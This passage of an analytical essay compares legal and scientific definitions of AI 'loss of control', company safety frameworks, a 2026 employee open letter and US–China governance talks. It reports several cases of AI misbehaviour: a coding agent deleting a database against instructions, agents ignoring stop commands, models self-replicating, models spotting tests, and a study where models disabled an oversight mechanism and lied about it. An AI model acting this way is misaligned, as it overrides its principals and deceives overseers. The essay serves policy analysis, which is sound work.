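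Regulators have chosen broader terms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025), which companies can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the rest of the passage, which lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes. The word "reliably" matters most. Stix and colleagues say that a model that cheats on a test arguably already meets this definition, because its user can't reliably direct it to do the task.

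A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines a system as out of control if, among other things, it "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", exceeds its intended scope, or subverts a shutdown mechanism. The bill would require the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely such scenarios are.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report loss of control to the state as a "critical safety incident", but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The act does not define "loss of control". Two other kinds of reportable incident partly fill this gap. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include a model evading its developer's control and causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring,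 outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The table applies the definitions to four cases. The first resembles a real incident that Stix and colleagues describe, and the others are invented.

| Case | EU code | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | SB 53 | *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
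| A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, and staff stop it | Arguably | Yes | No, nobody is hurt | No | No |
| An agent running machinery ignores the stop command for an hour, and a worker dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, people soon regain control | No |
| Copies of a model spread to thousands of computers, and removing them takes a year and billions of dollars | Yes | Yes | If it injures people or does enough damage | Yes | Depends on whether the way back was "clear" |
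| Officials rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer govern without it | Doubtful, since they could still shut it down | No | No | No, it leaves passive loss aside | Yes, if there is no clear way back |

No case counts under all five definitions, partly because they serve different purposes. If a law required a report only once nobody could regain control, the regulator would receive it too late to use it, so a law needs a definition that covers small failures. Scientists assessing catastrophes need a narrower one that doesn't include every coding agent that disobeys an instruction. SB 53 requires an injury, which is meant to separate serious failures from trivial ones, but injury is a poor guide to how much control people have lost. A model that ran undetected on outside servers for a month and hurt nobody would be more alarming than the machinery accident, yet developers would have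 to report it only if it fitted one of the other categories.

The definitions also differ on who must lose control. Suppose criminals steal a model and use it for fraud. The developer can no longer direct it or shut it down, but the thieves can. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, control is not lost, because the system would have to be outside "anyone's" control. Under the senators' bill, control probably is lost, because the model pursues goals that its designers did not intend. The EU code refers to "humans", which fits either reading.

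Stix and colleagues suggest replacing the single term "loss of control" with three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They derived the degrees from 130 publications, in which they found 40 scenarios that could qualify as loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in extinction. They put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure adapted from a US assessment of national risks.

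The three degrees are a sensible addition because they let an official treat the deleted database as a warning without calling it a catastrophe. The measurement behind them is weaker. The graph plots severity against persistence, the difficulty of stopping the harm, but uses the same economic estimate for both. It therefore can't distinguish a very expensive accident that ends in an hour from an equally expensive one that nobody can stop, and the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition depends on that distinction.

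### Companies and their employees

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies use different names for the danger. Stix and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's framework commits the company to assessing capabilities that a system could use to "undermine human control". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and lists undermining safeguards only as a subject for further research. OpenAI discusses loss of control by name in some of the system cards it publishes with new models, as one of several societal impacts. Anthropic tends to write about "sabotage" and has published sabotage risk reports on its models.

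The narrower terms have a practical advantage because a company can test for sabotage or self-improvement more easily than for loss of control. But all three companies look mainly for what a model might do against its overseers, and none of these terms covers passive loss of control. A company that sells AI also has little commercial reason to measure whether its customers depend too much on AI.

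On 28 July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The newsletter writer thezvi reported 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the number had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories include senior leaders such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

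The letter's signatories write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One reason, quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), is that governments, companies and the public may have to "buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. People would then control the speed of a whole field of research, which is broader than the weapon, decision or system covered by the texts on weapons, credit and high-risk AI.

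According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter "doesn't call for a stop or a pause", and thezvi reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination. This request is much more modest than those in two texts from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's 2023 letter called for an immediate pause. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". Unlike "Pacing the Frontier", which gives developers no new duty, the statement puts the burden of proof on them.

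The employees argue for international action because no company or country can slow the field by itself. Events that summer partly support this argument. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own. The US government could evidently hold back particular American products, but doing so doesn't slow anyone abroad and gives rivals time to catch up.

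### The Accord and the US–China dialogue

Two government texts followed in September 2026, and neither appears to include what the letter requested. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In business, "internal controls" are a company's procedures for checking its own conduct. They may well help keep AI under control, since a company that doesn't follow its own safety rules is unlikely to notice a model breaking them. But a company could have excellent procedures for approving and recording its decisions and still release a model that nobody can reliably direct. Whether the Accord affects people's ability to direct models depends on what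 the auditors examine.

Four days earlier, after Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing calls the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune. Both are arrangements for communication, whereas the two governments' 2024 statement committed them to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

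They may also mean different things by control. In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction, quotes him on measures "to forestall loss of control". But DigiChina finds no clear sign that China's leaders are worried about alignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published a day before the speech, leaned towards a wider idea that includes preserving human judgment and power. This is closer to passive loss of control, which the American companies' frameworks mostly leave out.

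Other governments may not share the priority at all. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a 2026 summit session. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Safety is a broader category than human control, but this is one of the few recent comparisons between types of author, and it suggests that governments don't always press hardest for control.

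### The dispute over the term

Some experts think loss of control won't happen. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, they argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The documents that define the term most carefully don't yet contradict them. In February 2026 the report found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In August the Singapore Consensus still described evidence about particular component capabilities, not evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control. Experts disagree about how far those capabilities will develop, whether systems will tend to use them against people, and where people will deploy those systems.

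A second objection is political. The first work that the 2023 letter cites is a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four rejected the letter within days. They argued that the harm comes from what companies already do, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from it. On this view, warnings about uncontrollable AI also make the companies' products sound more powerful than they are.

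The phrase supports this complaint, because it doesn't say who lost control. When a bank's software discriminates, people ask who bought and approved it, but "control is lost" makes the event sound like something nobody caused. Yet somebody had given the coding agent permission to change the database it deleted. Stix and colleagues mainly advise developers and users to limit where a system operates, what it can access and what it may do without asking. They also worry that loose use of the term will lead to "crying wolf" and make people dismiss the real danger.

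The better texts keep someone responsible. SB 53 and the EU code place duties on developers, and the Singapore Consensus notes that loss of control could result from a deliberate decision to release a highly autonomous system. The objection applies more strongly to the 2023 letter, which asks laboratories to pause and calls for liability for harm caused by AI, but says less about who should answer for the systems already on sale.

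Supporters of the term reply that existing oversight duties assume a system that people can oversee. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system. If a CV-screening tool's stop button works in a thousand tests, engineers have good evidence that it will work for the recruiter. The same tests would be much weaker evidence about a model that can recognise a test and behave differently in it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

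Those experiments were artificial, and the instruction encouraged misbehaviour. They still show that a developer could meet the wording of an oversight duty without anyone knowing whether the oversight works, which is a good reason for separate rules on frontier models. The older rules remain necessary, because a frontier model that screens job applicants can discriminate today.

The two sides have most in common on passive loss of control. An official who accepts an AI system's advice because she has stopped checking it shows the automation bias that researchers have documented in courts and police forces. If most of her colleagues do the same for ten years, nobody in the ministry may remember how to decide without the system. Critics could see this as a present harm, and supporters as a slow form of the danger they fear. But the EU code barely covers passive loss of control, SB 53 doesn't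 cover it, and Stix and colleagues left gradual human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.
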